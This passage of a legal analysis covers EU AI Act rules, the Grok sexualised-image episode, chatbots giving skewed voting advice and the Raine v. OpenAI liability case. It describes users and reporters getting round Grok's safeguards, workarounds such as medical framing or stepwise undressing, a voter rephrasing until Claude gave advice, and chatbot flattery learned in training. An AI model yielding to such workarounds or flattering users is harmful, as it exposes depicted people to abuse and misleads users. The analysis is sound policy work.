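|---|---|
| The laboratory's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A CV tool from another company in the laboratory's group | AI Office |
| A CV tool from an independent software company | National authority |
| The laboratory's own safety system for a public water supply | National authority, because critical infrastructure is excepted |
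| The laboratory's own talking bear | National authority, because regulated products are excepted |
| A system built into a designated very large online platform | AI Office, whoever made the model |

The other exceptions concern the administration of justice and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

Joint supervision should help when safeguards are split between a model and a system. Because the AI Office supervises both, it can examine whether the model is still safe if the laboratory removes a filter from its chatbot. It can inspect the laboratory's premises, order access to the chatbot and make the laboratory's commitments legally binding. It can enforce its orders with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to look into it, and the office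 must reply within four months on whether it will act.

The arrangement does not cover independent customers. When an employer uses the laboratory's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the laboratory and a national authority supervises the employer. If the chatbot ranks job applicants unfairly, the AI Office can examine how the laboratory built and described it, and the national authority can examine how the personnel manager used the ranking.

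## Grok's sexualised images: a foreseeable misuse answered with a ban

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and has built it into X, the social network in the same corporate group. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that let users change any picture on the platform, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Some users had Grok remove people's clothes, partly or completely, and many of the results appeared on X itself. Some of the people depicted were children.

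The best available estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days from 29 December, and scaled up from the sexualised ones to estimate a total of about 3 million, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more than an extrapolation can support. The 3 million figure is not a count of illegal images either, because the group included people in underwear or swimwear and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

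The companies changed the safeguards in stages. On 7 January 2026, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of famous women and of minors. Two days later, X stopped non-paying users from requesting images from the Grok account, but paying subscribers could carry on as before. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that X would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

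Reuters reporters then tested the new limits with photos of themselves and colleagues. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, sometimes after they had said the person did not consent. Rival chatbots refused the same or very similar requests. In October, the British regulator Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

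### What the AI Act covered in January 2026

Annex III does not list image editing as a high-risk use. Its biometric uses concern identifying people, categorising them or recognising their emotions, and altering a photo does none of these. Grok was not part of a regulated product either. The Article 9 duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse would therefore not have covered it, even if the high-risk rules had already applied. The draft high-risk guidelines would not change this, because a provider that says nothing about a use can bring its system under the high-risk rules only if that use is listed.

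xAI did have duties for its models, and it had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. But the additional duties for the most capable models cover only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and small apps had been undressing people in photos since at least 2019. xAI's critics could reply that Grok's place inside a huge social network made the harm systemic, and that signatories of the Code must look for risks to fundamental rights. The reply is right about reach, but reach alone is not enough. In any case, the Commission could not yet fine model providers.

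The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, too late for this episode (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). They require machine-readable marks on generated content and visible labels on deepfakes, but neither would have helped much. A fake nude image humiliates the person in it whether or not it carries a label, and people on X could often see that Grok had made the picture. Moreover, the duty to label deepfakes falls on deployers, and a private user of X is not one.

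Eight prohibitions were already in force, but none of them mentioned intimate images.

### The Digital Services Act as a fallback

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, already applied to X. Its strictest duties cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, such a platform must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to minors and to fundamental rights. Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

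"Systemic risk" has a broader meaning in the DSA than in the AI Act, because it depends on how a large service works and how people use or abuse it, regardless of how advanced the technology is. The DSA therefore required X to consider what its users would do with the edit button, while the AI Act required no such assessment from xAI.

X seems not to have made that assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, although Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. One of the reports classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's treatment of child protection mostly concerned checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which does little to protect a child whose photo an adult has uploaded.

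Authorities opened investigations under both the DSA and data-protection law almost immediately, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The Commission began formal DSA proceedings on 26 January 2026, partly to establish whether X had assessed Grok's risks before launching its features in the EU. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. Ofcom also opened a case under British law in January. By October it was deciding whether X had met its duties, with a focus on illegal content and the handling of complaints.

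The DSA is a weaker fallback against smaller services, because its strictest duties do not cover them. Most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such material, 46 of them women. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Some of the other results were search records for pages that may never have contained an image, so the total measures exposure more than finished deepfakes. The DSA also sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas new American and British rules allow 48 hours.

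Article 34 required X to assess the risk in advance. Takedown requests act only after the harm is done, but Shultz and colleagues say this of EU law as a whole.

### The new prohibition

The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment did not include a ban on these systems. EU governments added one to their position at the last minute in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the amendment (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*). The European Parliament also wanted a ban, with an exemption for systems whose safety measures effectively prevented such images. Parliament and the governments reached a political agreement on 7 May, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

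The European Union wrote the ban as two new points in Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It does not require an identifiable child, so it also covers the fully synthetic material that INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) describes. An exception for defences under national law can protect work such as police investigations.

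Under Article 5(1a), a provider may not market a system that produces either kind of material if one of two conditions is met. The first is that producing the material is the system's intended purpose. The second is that the system's design, training, capabilities or user functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

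| System | Purpose condition | Safeguards condition | May the provider sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App advertised for undressing people in photos | Met | Irrelevant | No |
| General image editor that undresses people on request and forbids this only in its terms | Not met | Met | No |
| The same editor with refusals, filters and abuse reporting that stop nearly all attempts | Not met | Probably not met | Probably yes |
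| Editor that can put people in swimwear but cannot produce nudity or sexual activity | Not met | Not met | Yes |
| Tool for adult performers that reliably verifies the consent of everyone depicted | Not met | Not met | Yes |

The law firm William Fry points out that a system's capability alone does not trigger the ban. The firm also thinks that a provider relying only on its contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. A laboratory can keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class by consistently prohibiting high-risk uses in writing, but to comply with Article 5(1a) it also needs technical safeguards.

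#### How much prevention is enough

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could take, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and responding to reports. The measures have to be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. This is milder than Article 5(1a), which refers to measures that "reliably prevent" it. If an image editor received a million requests for nude images of real people in a month and blocked 99.9% of them, it would still produce 1,000 images. The recital's wording might allow this, but it would be hard to call prevention reliable if the same workaround succeeded for everyone who tried it.

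Providers must also plan for foreseeable ways round their safeguards, such as describing the picture as a medical illustration or removing the clothing in several small steps. Machinery standards similarly distinguish an operator who bypasses a safeguard with tape from an electrician who rewires the control cabinet. For AI, the equivalent of rewiring is "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether this includes removing a model's refusals through further training, which can take very little effort but has a large effect. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to explicitly cover the misuse of models with published weights.

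The ban is not retroactive, but Grok as it worked in December 2025 would very probably have met the second condition. The edit button made the result easy to foresee and repeat, and rival chatbots' refusals suggest better safeguards were available. The first condition would have been harder to prove. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for sexual content, which is not the same as advertising images of people who have not consented. The Reuters tests would not settle the matter either, because the reporters asked for provocative and humiliating poses, not full nudity.

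Some of the Grok images would fall outside the new ban. According to recital 12, the ban does not affect realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. An image editor that does no more than put a colleague in a bikini without her consent is therefore outside point (ba), even though the picture can humiliate her. The definition of child sexual abuse material also requires more than revealing clothing. Other laws, including data-protection law and national criminal law, may still apply to these pictures.

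#### Users and enforcement

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to produce the prohibited material, not if the system produces it by accident. This holds even if the provider had good safeguards and the deployer got round them. A private person who uses AI to undress a neighbour in a photo is not a deployer, so the AI Act does not apply to him. Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women requires member states to make sharing such images a crime where it is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to do so.

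The AI Office supervises Grok under the amended Article 75, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. It published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

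### "Objective" and "effect" in the ban on manipulation

An older prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), also covers some unintended harm. It applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission's 2021 proposal had covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Because the Act added "effect", an authority does not have to prove that distortion was the aim.

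It is uncertain how far this goes, because the word "purposefully" still qualifies "manipulative". If a chatbot flatters users into bad investments because flattery scored well during training, the provider could argue that nobody chose the technique. Recital 29 helps both sides. It requires no intention to harm, but says that an intention to distort behaviour may not be assumed if the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* offer a non-binding interpretation.

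The ban on manipulative AI in Article 5(1)(a) would not have stopped Grok's images, because the users knew what they were asking for and the people in the photos made no decision that anyone could distort.

The two bans also treat safeguards differently. Good safeguards are no defence once all the elements of Article 5(1)(a) are present. If legislators had written the ban on intimate images the same way, a single failed filter could have made any image generator illegal. They wanted providers to stay free to develop image generation, so they added a safeguards test to that ban. In return, an authority enforcing it does not have to prove that a particular image caused significant harm or changed anyone's behaviour.

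### Bans written one harm at a time

A specific ban makes it fairly clear what a company has to test. An engineer can try thousands of prompts, count the prohibited images and compare the count with those for other products. Article 55 gives much less guidance on which risks to look for. With a ban, authorities also don't have to argue about whether the harm is serious enough to regulate.

The ban applied within a year of the edit button's arrival, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The speed was partly luck, because an amendment was already being negotiated for other reasons and the four governments could threaten to hold it up. The next harm may appear when no suitable bill is under negotiation.

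The new ban's main weakness is that it leaves out other misuses that are just as foreseeable. A general image editor that cannot produce nudity can still show a woman with bruises, in a prison uniform or at an extremist rally she never attended. A general audio tool can imitate her voice in a call asking her parents for money. The Commission has to keep Article 5 under review, but adding a prohibition takes a full legislative procedure. The Commission can add uses to Annex III much faster, by a delegated act.

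Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best response when authorities could vigorously enforce existing law. This objection is strong for Grok, because X already had to assess and reduce the risk, but weaker for a small undressing app outside a large platform. Even the new ban may miss some businesses that help such apps. Shultz and colleagues found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" sites, which place links to undressing tools beside a named politician's portrait or biography. Article 5 may not apply to the owner of such a site, who may neither supply nor use the AI system.

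Legislators could instead extend the safeguards condition to all serious harms. Providers of general-purpose systems would then need reasonable technical protection against any serious misuse that is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. This would resemble the duty that the Spanish presidency proposed in 2023 and would cover new uses as they appeared. But a provider would have to guess which harms counted as serious, and could be fined 7% of turnover if it guessed wrong. Hacker, Engel and Mauer's objection to making developers manage every conceivable high-risk use would apply again.

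A narrower reform would keep a list of prohibited outcomes, apply the same safeguards test to each, and let the Commission add to the list by delegated act. Companies would still know what to test for, and the Commission could require providers to guard against voice-cloning fraud, for example, without another amendment to the Act. The Commission would probably still add most harms only after people had suffered them.

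## Chatbots that give voting advice: influence without intent

Legislators needed a new prohibition for intimate images because no high-risk use covered them, but Annex III does cover elections. Point 8(b) lists systems "intended to be used for influencing" the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output does not reach people directly, such as software that organises a campaign.

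A chatbot that canvasses for a political party clearly counts as a system intended to influence an election. But suppose a voter tells the laboratory's general chatbot her views on taxes, housing and migration, asks which party to choose, and the chatbot names one. The laboratory did not intend to influence an election and gains nothing from her vote, yet the answer may change how she votes.

### The Dutch test

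On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. According to Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority based fictitious voter profiles on validated Dutch voting aids and represented the parties evenly. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report 200 profiles for each party in parliament, whereas Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. The authority asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each profile and compared the results with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established questionnaires that match voters with parties.

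Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. With profiles spread evenly across the 15 parties in parliament, an accurate adviser would have put one of these two first about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never suggested the farmers' party BBB or the Christian Democratic CDA, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

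Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, suggested that a system built to predict likely words will pick whichever party seems a safe choice for the voter's side of politics. This probably explains much of the result, since the two parties led the forecasts. It does not explain why the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. According to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, the authority attributed the problems to the way chatbots work and did not allege deliberate bias.

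The test measured the chatbots' answers, not whether those answers changed votes. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots seldom put first, narrowly won the election, so they did not decide it. But in such a close contest, even a small influence could have changed which party came first. The authority tested the same four chatbots again before the 2026 municipal elections and found that they systematically overlooked local parties (NL Times, *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*).

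The authority called on providers to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It also said AI systems that give such advice should start to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, for example on accuracy and consistency. But it said in the same press release that chatbots "were not developed as voting aids". That is the best argument a provider could make for staying outside point 8(b) under a test based on intended purpose.

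### How far a conversation moves voters

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots' influence on voters in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). They randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election, and measured support on a 100-point scale. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect that earlier research had found for television-style advertisements. Opposition voters moved by around 10 points in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100).

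A 3.9-point shift does not mean that 3.9% of the voters changed sides, because most people can warm slightly to a candidate and still vote against her. The participants had also agreed to the conversation, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. More importantly, the researchers had told the models to persuade, so the results are good evidence about campaign chatbots, which point 8(b) already covers, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that nobody has told to take sides.

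An older experiment is closer to that situation. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three language models over five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to favour anyone, but Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The models are old, and a single experiment in a two-party contest is weak evidence about a Dutch election with more than 20 parties. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can influence voters without anyone intending it.

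Newer systems may be more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on attitudes to immigration with 5,198 people, which found no distinguishable difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) described AI systems that had beaten elite debaters. Neither experiment measured accidental influence on votes.

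### The Commission's draft reading

The European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines set two conditions for point 8(b). The system's intended purpose must be to influence an election or people's voting behaviour, and people must receive its output directly. Voting behaviour includes turnout, so a chatbot designed to discourage people from voting would qualify. A system that meets both conditions is high-risk regardless of who uses it or whether it succeeds.

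| System | Commission's draft view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that argues for a candidate on a party's behalf | High-risk | Its purpose is to persuade voters |
| Software that targets political advertisements | High-risk | It aims to influence potential voters |
| Application that asks for a voter's views and names the closest party | High-risk | Its recommendations can steer voters |
| Social media feed that recommends political posts among others | Outside point 8(b) | Any influence is unintentional |
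| Program that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver | Outside point 8(b) | It only helps to prepare the campaign |
| Election authority's chatbot that gives polling times and places | Outside point 8(b) | It gives neutral information |
| Program that checks the tone of campaign texts people have written | Exempt | It only improves completed human work |

The voting application is less obvious than the Commission suggests. Its maker could honestly say that it wants to inform voters and does not care whom they choose. The Dutch authority describes StemWijzer and Kieskompas in that way, as sources of information that do not give voting advice. The Commission's reason for including such applications is that personalised recommendations can steer people towards a party, which is an argument about effect. (A questionnaire with fixed scoring rules would escape anyway, because the Commission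 does not regard it as an AI system.)

The Commission says that a general-purpose chatbot stays outside point 8(b) if it has "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral facts about procedures, parties and candidates. This suggests that a chatbot without such safeguards may be high-risk, although the same paragraph requires a system to be directed towards electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". Missing safeguards may show that a provider was careless or wanted to save money, but they are poor evidence that it wanted to influence an election.

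The draft's general rule on broadly marketed systems would help the Commission here, because it treats a high-risk use as intended unless the provider excludes it. Under that rule, however, consistent written limits are enough to exclude a use, while the election examples concern what the chatbot does when someone asks. The draft does not make clear which approach applies to a laboratory whose terms forbid voting advice but whose chatbot gives it anyway.

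#### The democracy group's critique

In *Intentionality Unlocked* (3 September 2026), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the draft as much broader than it had expected. It had previously argued that requiring intention made it very difficult to bring any AI application within point 8(b). It now reads the sentence on safeguards as extending the high-risk class to some general chatbots, but complains that the rule is "somewhat buried in the drafting". It wants the Commission to say when these chatbots are in scope and which safeguards are enough.

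Safeguards vary in strength. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude initially declined, and she then made her request more specific. Almost every large chatbot could meet a standard that accepts a refusal even if the chatbot abandons it after a second question, but probably none could meet one that requires the refusal to hold under any wording. The Commission could adopt the middle position used in the ban on sexual images, which requires reasonable measures against workarounds that a provider can foresee.

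The organisation's other proposals show how hard it is to apply one test consistently. It wants point 8(b) to cover software that analyses voter data if the results feed directly into messages to voters. The aim is sensible, but voters never see the analysis, and point 8(b) excludes systems whose output they are not directly exposed to. The Commission could cover the software by treating it and the messaging tool as one combined system. The organisation also wants point 8(b) to cover recommender systems that someone has specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. That fits the existing wording better, because the tuning is evidence of intention.

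By contrast, it recommends excluding software that checks lists of eligible voters, even though mistakes could affect who votes. Here it relies on the software's administrative purpose and accepts the risk of an unintended effect.

### Declared aim or predictable effect

Point 8(b) can be read as depending only on what the provider says its system is for. The Act's wording favours this reading, since legislators added "effect" to the ban on manipulation but wrote only "intended" in Annex III. In 2023, Parliament also wanted to list the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, whether or not they were meant to influence elections, but the final Act left them out.

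A test based on declared purpose covers campaign chatbots and specialised voting aids. *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a set of Dutch parliamentary questions with the interior minister's answers, discusses several AI voting aids that appeared before the municipal elections. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Claude. Local politicians and journalists had found errors in such tools, including recommendations for parties that were not standing. The founder of keus.nl took it offline. Under the Commission's draft, a tool like this would be high-risk because its declared purpose was to match voters with parties.

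All four chatbots in the Dutch study, however, would avoid high-risk classification as long as their providers described them as general assistants. The intended-purpose test also covers some systems that deserve lighter treatment. A charity's chatbot that encourages first-time voters to turn out would be high-risk because it is meant to influence voting behaviour, even if it never mentions a party. Someone who builds a careful voting aid from party manifestos would face the full high-risk duties, while the provider of a general chatbot would face none of them, even though the chatbot could give worse advice to far more people.

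The alternative is to ask whether influence on voters is a predictable effect of the system. The chatbots in the Dutch test would then very probably qualify, because people were already asking them for advice and the authority could reproduce the skewed answers with standard profiles. This use is likely to grow. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) reports that 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 get news from chatbots, compared with 5% of the whole population.

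But a test of predictable effect would also catch systems that do nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues found that their models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, although some of the claims were inaccurate. If a chatbot correctly explains that a party wants to raise a voter's rent, she may well change her vote. Under such a test, the more useful a chatbot's political information is, the more likely it is to be high-risk. News summaries and translations of manifestos could qualify too.

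Providers would probably respond by blocking political questions altogether, and people who find the answers informative would lose them. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to feel better informed after asking a chatbot about politics. He suggests that voters ask chatbots about the parties but not for a recommendation. Wahl.Chat, a German chatbot from 2025, takes a similar approach. It answers from party manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed a point.

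A narrower test, building on Zhu's distinction, could place a general chatbot within point 8(b) if it foreseeably and repeatedly told people which party or candidate to choose and its provider had not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The provider could check for such recommendations before release, using profiles like those of the Dutch authority, without having to predict how anyone would vote. The chatbot could still explain policies. The test would not cover slant in ordinary answers, which may have moved voters in *Hidden Persuaders*, but regulating that slant would require someone to decide what counts as a neutral answer to every political question.

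The Commission's sentence on safeguards comes close to this narrower test, but non-binding guidelines are a weak basis for it when the Act refers to intention. The Commission also could not easily change the wording of Annex III. Article 7 lets it add or modify uses by delegated act only for systems "intended to be used" in one of the areas listed in Annex III. A provider of a general chatbot could repeat its objection there, so a secure solution would probably require amending the Act.

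Other rules fill only part of the gap. The Digital Services Act requires a risk assessment that covers elections, but the duty applies to a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates the service. The makers of all four chatbots have signed at least the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, but its category of harmful manipulation hardly covers an accidental bias toward two Dutch parties.

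The Dutch interior minister told parliament in March 2026 that national law gave too little basis for regulating general chatbots that people use as voting aids. No Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. His ministry was talking to the chatbot companies and warning voters, and he was considering whether the government should help ensure that voting aids are reliable. Dutch governments had until then avoided doing so to stay neutral in elections.

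## Raine v. OpenAI: misuse as a defence in product liability

Product-safety rules tell a company what to do before it sells a product. Liability law applies after someone has been harmed, when a court has to decide who pays. The court will also consider what use the maker should have expected, but the claim doesn't depend on whether the AI Act classes the product as high-risk. The provider of a general chatbot can therefore be liable for damages even if most of the Act's duties don't apply to the chatbot. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case in California, is the best-known attempt to hold such a provider liable.

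### The parents' claim and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims. Four allege defective design or failure to warn, with each theory brought once under strict liability and once under negligence. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death and a "survival action", which lets heirs pursue claims the dead person would have had.

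No court has yet tested the parents' allegations at trial. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations or flagged them for human review, using technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material. According to the law firm blog Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, the parents also claim that the memory and human-like manner of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made teenagers more vulnerable, and that OpenAI rushed the safety tests.

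In its court answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In the filing, as quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company's public statement, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), adds that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. The family replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

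The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated *Raine* and eleven other cases against OpenAI before one court in San Francisco. By July there were about two dozen cases, lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and the judge was only beginning to plan how they would proceed (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more suits followed on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the lawyers who brought them expect them to join the proceeding too. A ruling on OpenAI's misuse defence could be years away.

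### Design defect, failure to warn and misuse

Under strict liability, a maker that took reasonable care can still owe compensation for a defective product. California courts accept two ways of proving a defective design, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The injured person can show that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the harm, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

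The Raines rely on a test based on what ordinary consumers expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. California courts reserve this test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday use, and people have had little time to form expectations of chatbots. A jury could probably say whether a chatbot should keep talking to a child in crisis, but would find it harder to say how much a chatbot should remember.

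A jury weighing risks against benefits also considers whether a safer design was feasible. OpenAI's ability to block requests for copyrighted material is useful evidence of feasibility for the parents. OpenAI could reply that song lyrics are easier to recognise than despair, and that ending a conversation may leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. Neither reply is frivolous, but OpenAI would have the burden of proof.

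A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks the maker knew of, or could have known of, when it supplied the product. The parents say OpenAI gave families no adequate warning about psychological dependency. The 100 referrals to help are only a partial answer to this claim, because a message about a crisis line does not warn anyone about dependency, and a parent does not see messages inside a teenager's chat.

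Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a strict liability claim only if the maker proves that it was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the award. If an American jury assessed a press operator's injuries at $1 million and found him 30% at fault for taping a magnet to the safety switch, he would receive $700,000.

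OpenAI's terms of use therefore help it less than one might expect, because a maker can foresee a use that it forbids. OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, which suggests that the company had considered that use. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published that figure after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew earlier, but it makes such conversations hard to call extraordinary. It would also be hard for OpenAI to say that it did not expect teenage users, because it gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, as Bernard and Hendrix note.

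The claim that Adam deliberately got round the safeguards is a better argument. Its strength depends on how much effort this took, as it does when an operator bypasses a guard on a machine. If many users could do the same without special knowledge, OpenAI should have foreseen it. The referrals to help are more relevant to causation than to misuse. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's wrong and a death, with exceptions such as where the wrong produced an impulse the person could not control. OpenAI could succeed on causation even if its misuse defence fails.

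Foreseeability is harder to establish when a user harms someone else. OpenAI also faces suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. But foreseeability in product liability usually depends on the kind of use rather than one person's plans, so a court might consider violent misuse foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted this attack.

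### Is a chatbot app a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts developed the doctrine for physical goods. The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024.

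On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims continue. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under that distinction, a missing age check is part of the design, while a character's opinion about death is an expression. She reasoned that although conversations may have harmed the boy, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

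Lawyers disagree about how much Judge Conway decided. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the order as an advance for people who sue over software, whereas an article on Mondaq describes the product question as still open. The second, more cautious reading is better because Judge Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, other courts do not have to follow her order, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeal court considered the case.

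The distinction is also difficult to apply to *Raine*. A system that fails to end a conversation has a design problem, but the harm the parents describe came through words. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its California filings. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI has some support in California, where a judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms are not products for the purposes of product liability, but let negligence claims against them continue. The Raines have also pleaded negligence, so they could still win if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

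National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) identifies two further open questions. OpenAI may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech, or that the answers fall under Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. The Section 230 argument looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own system generates the answers.

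### The same facts under the new EU directive
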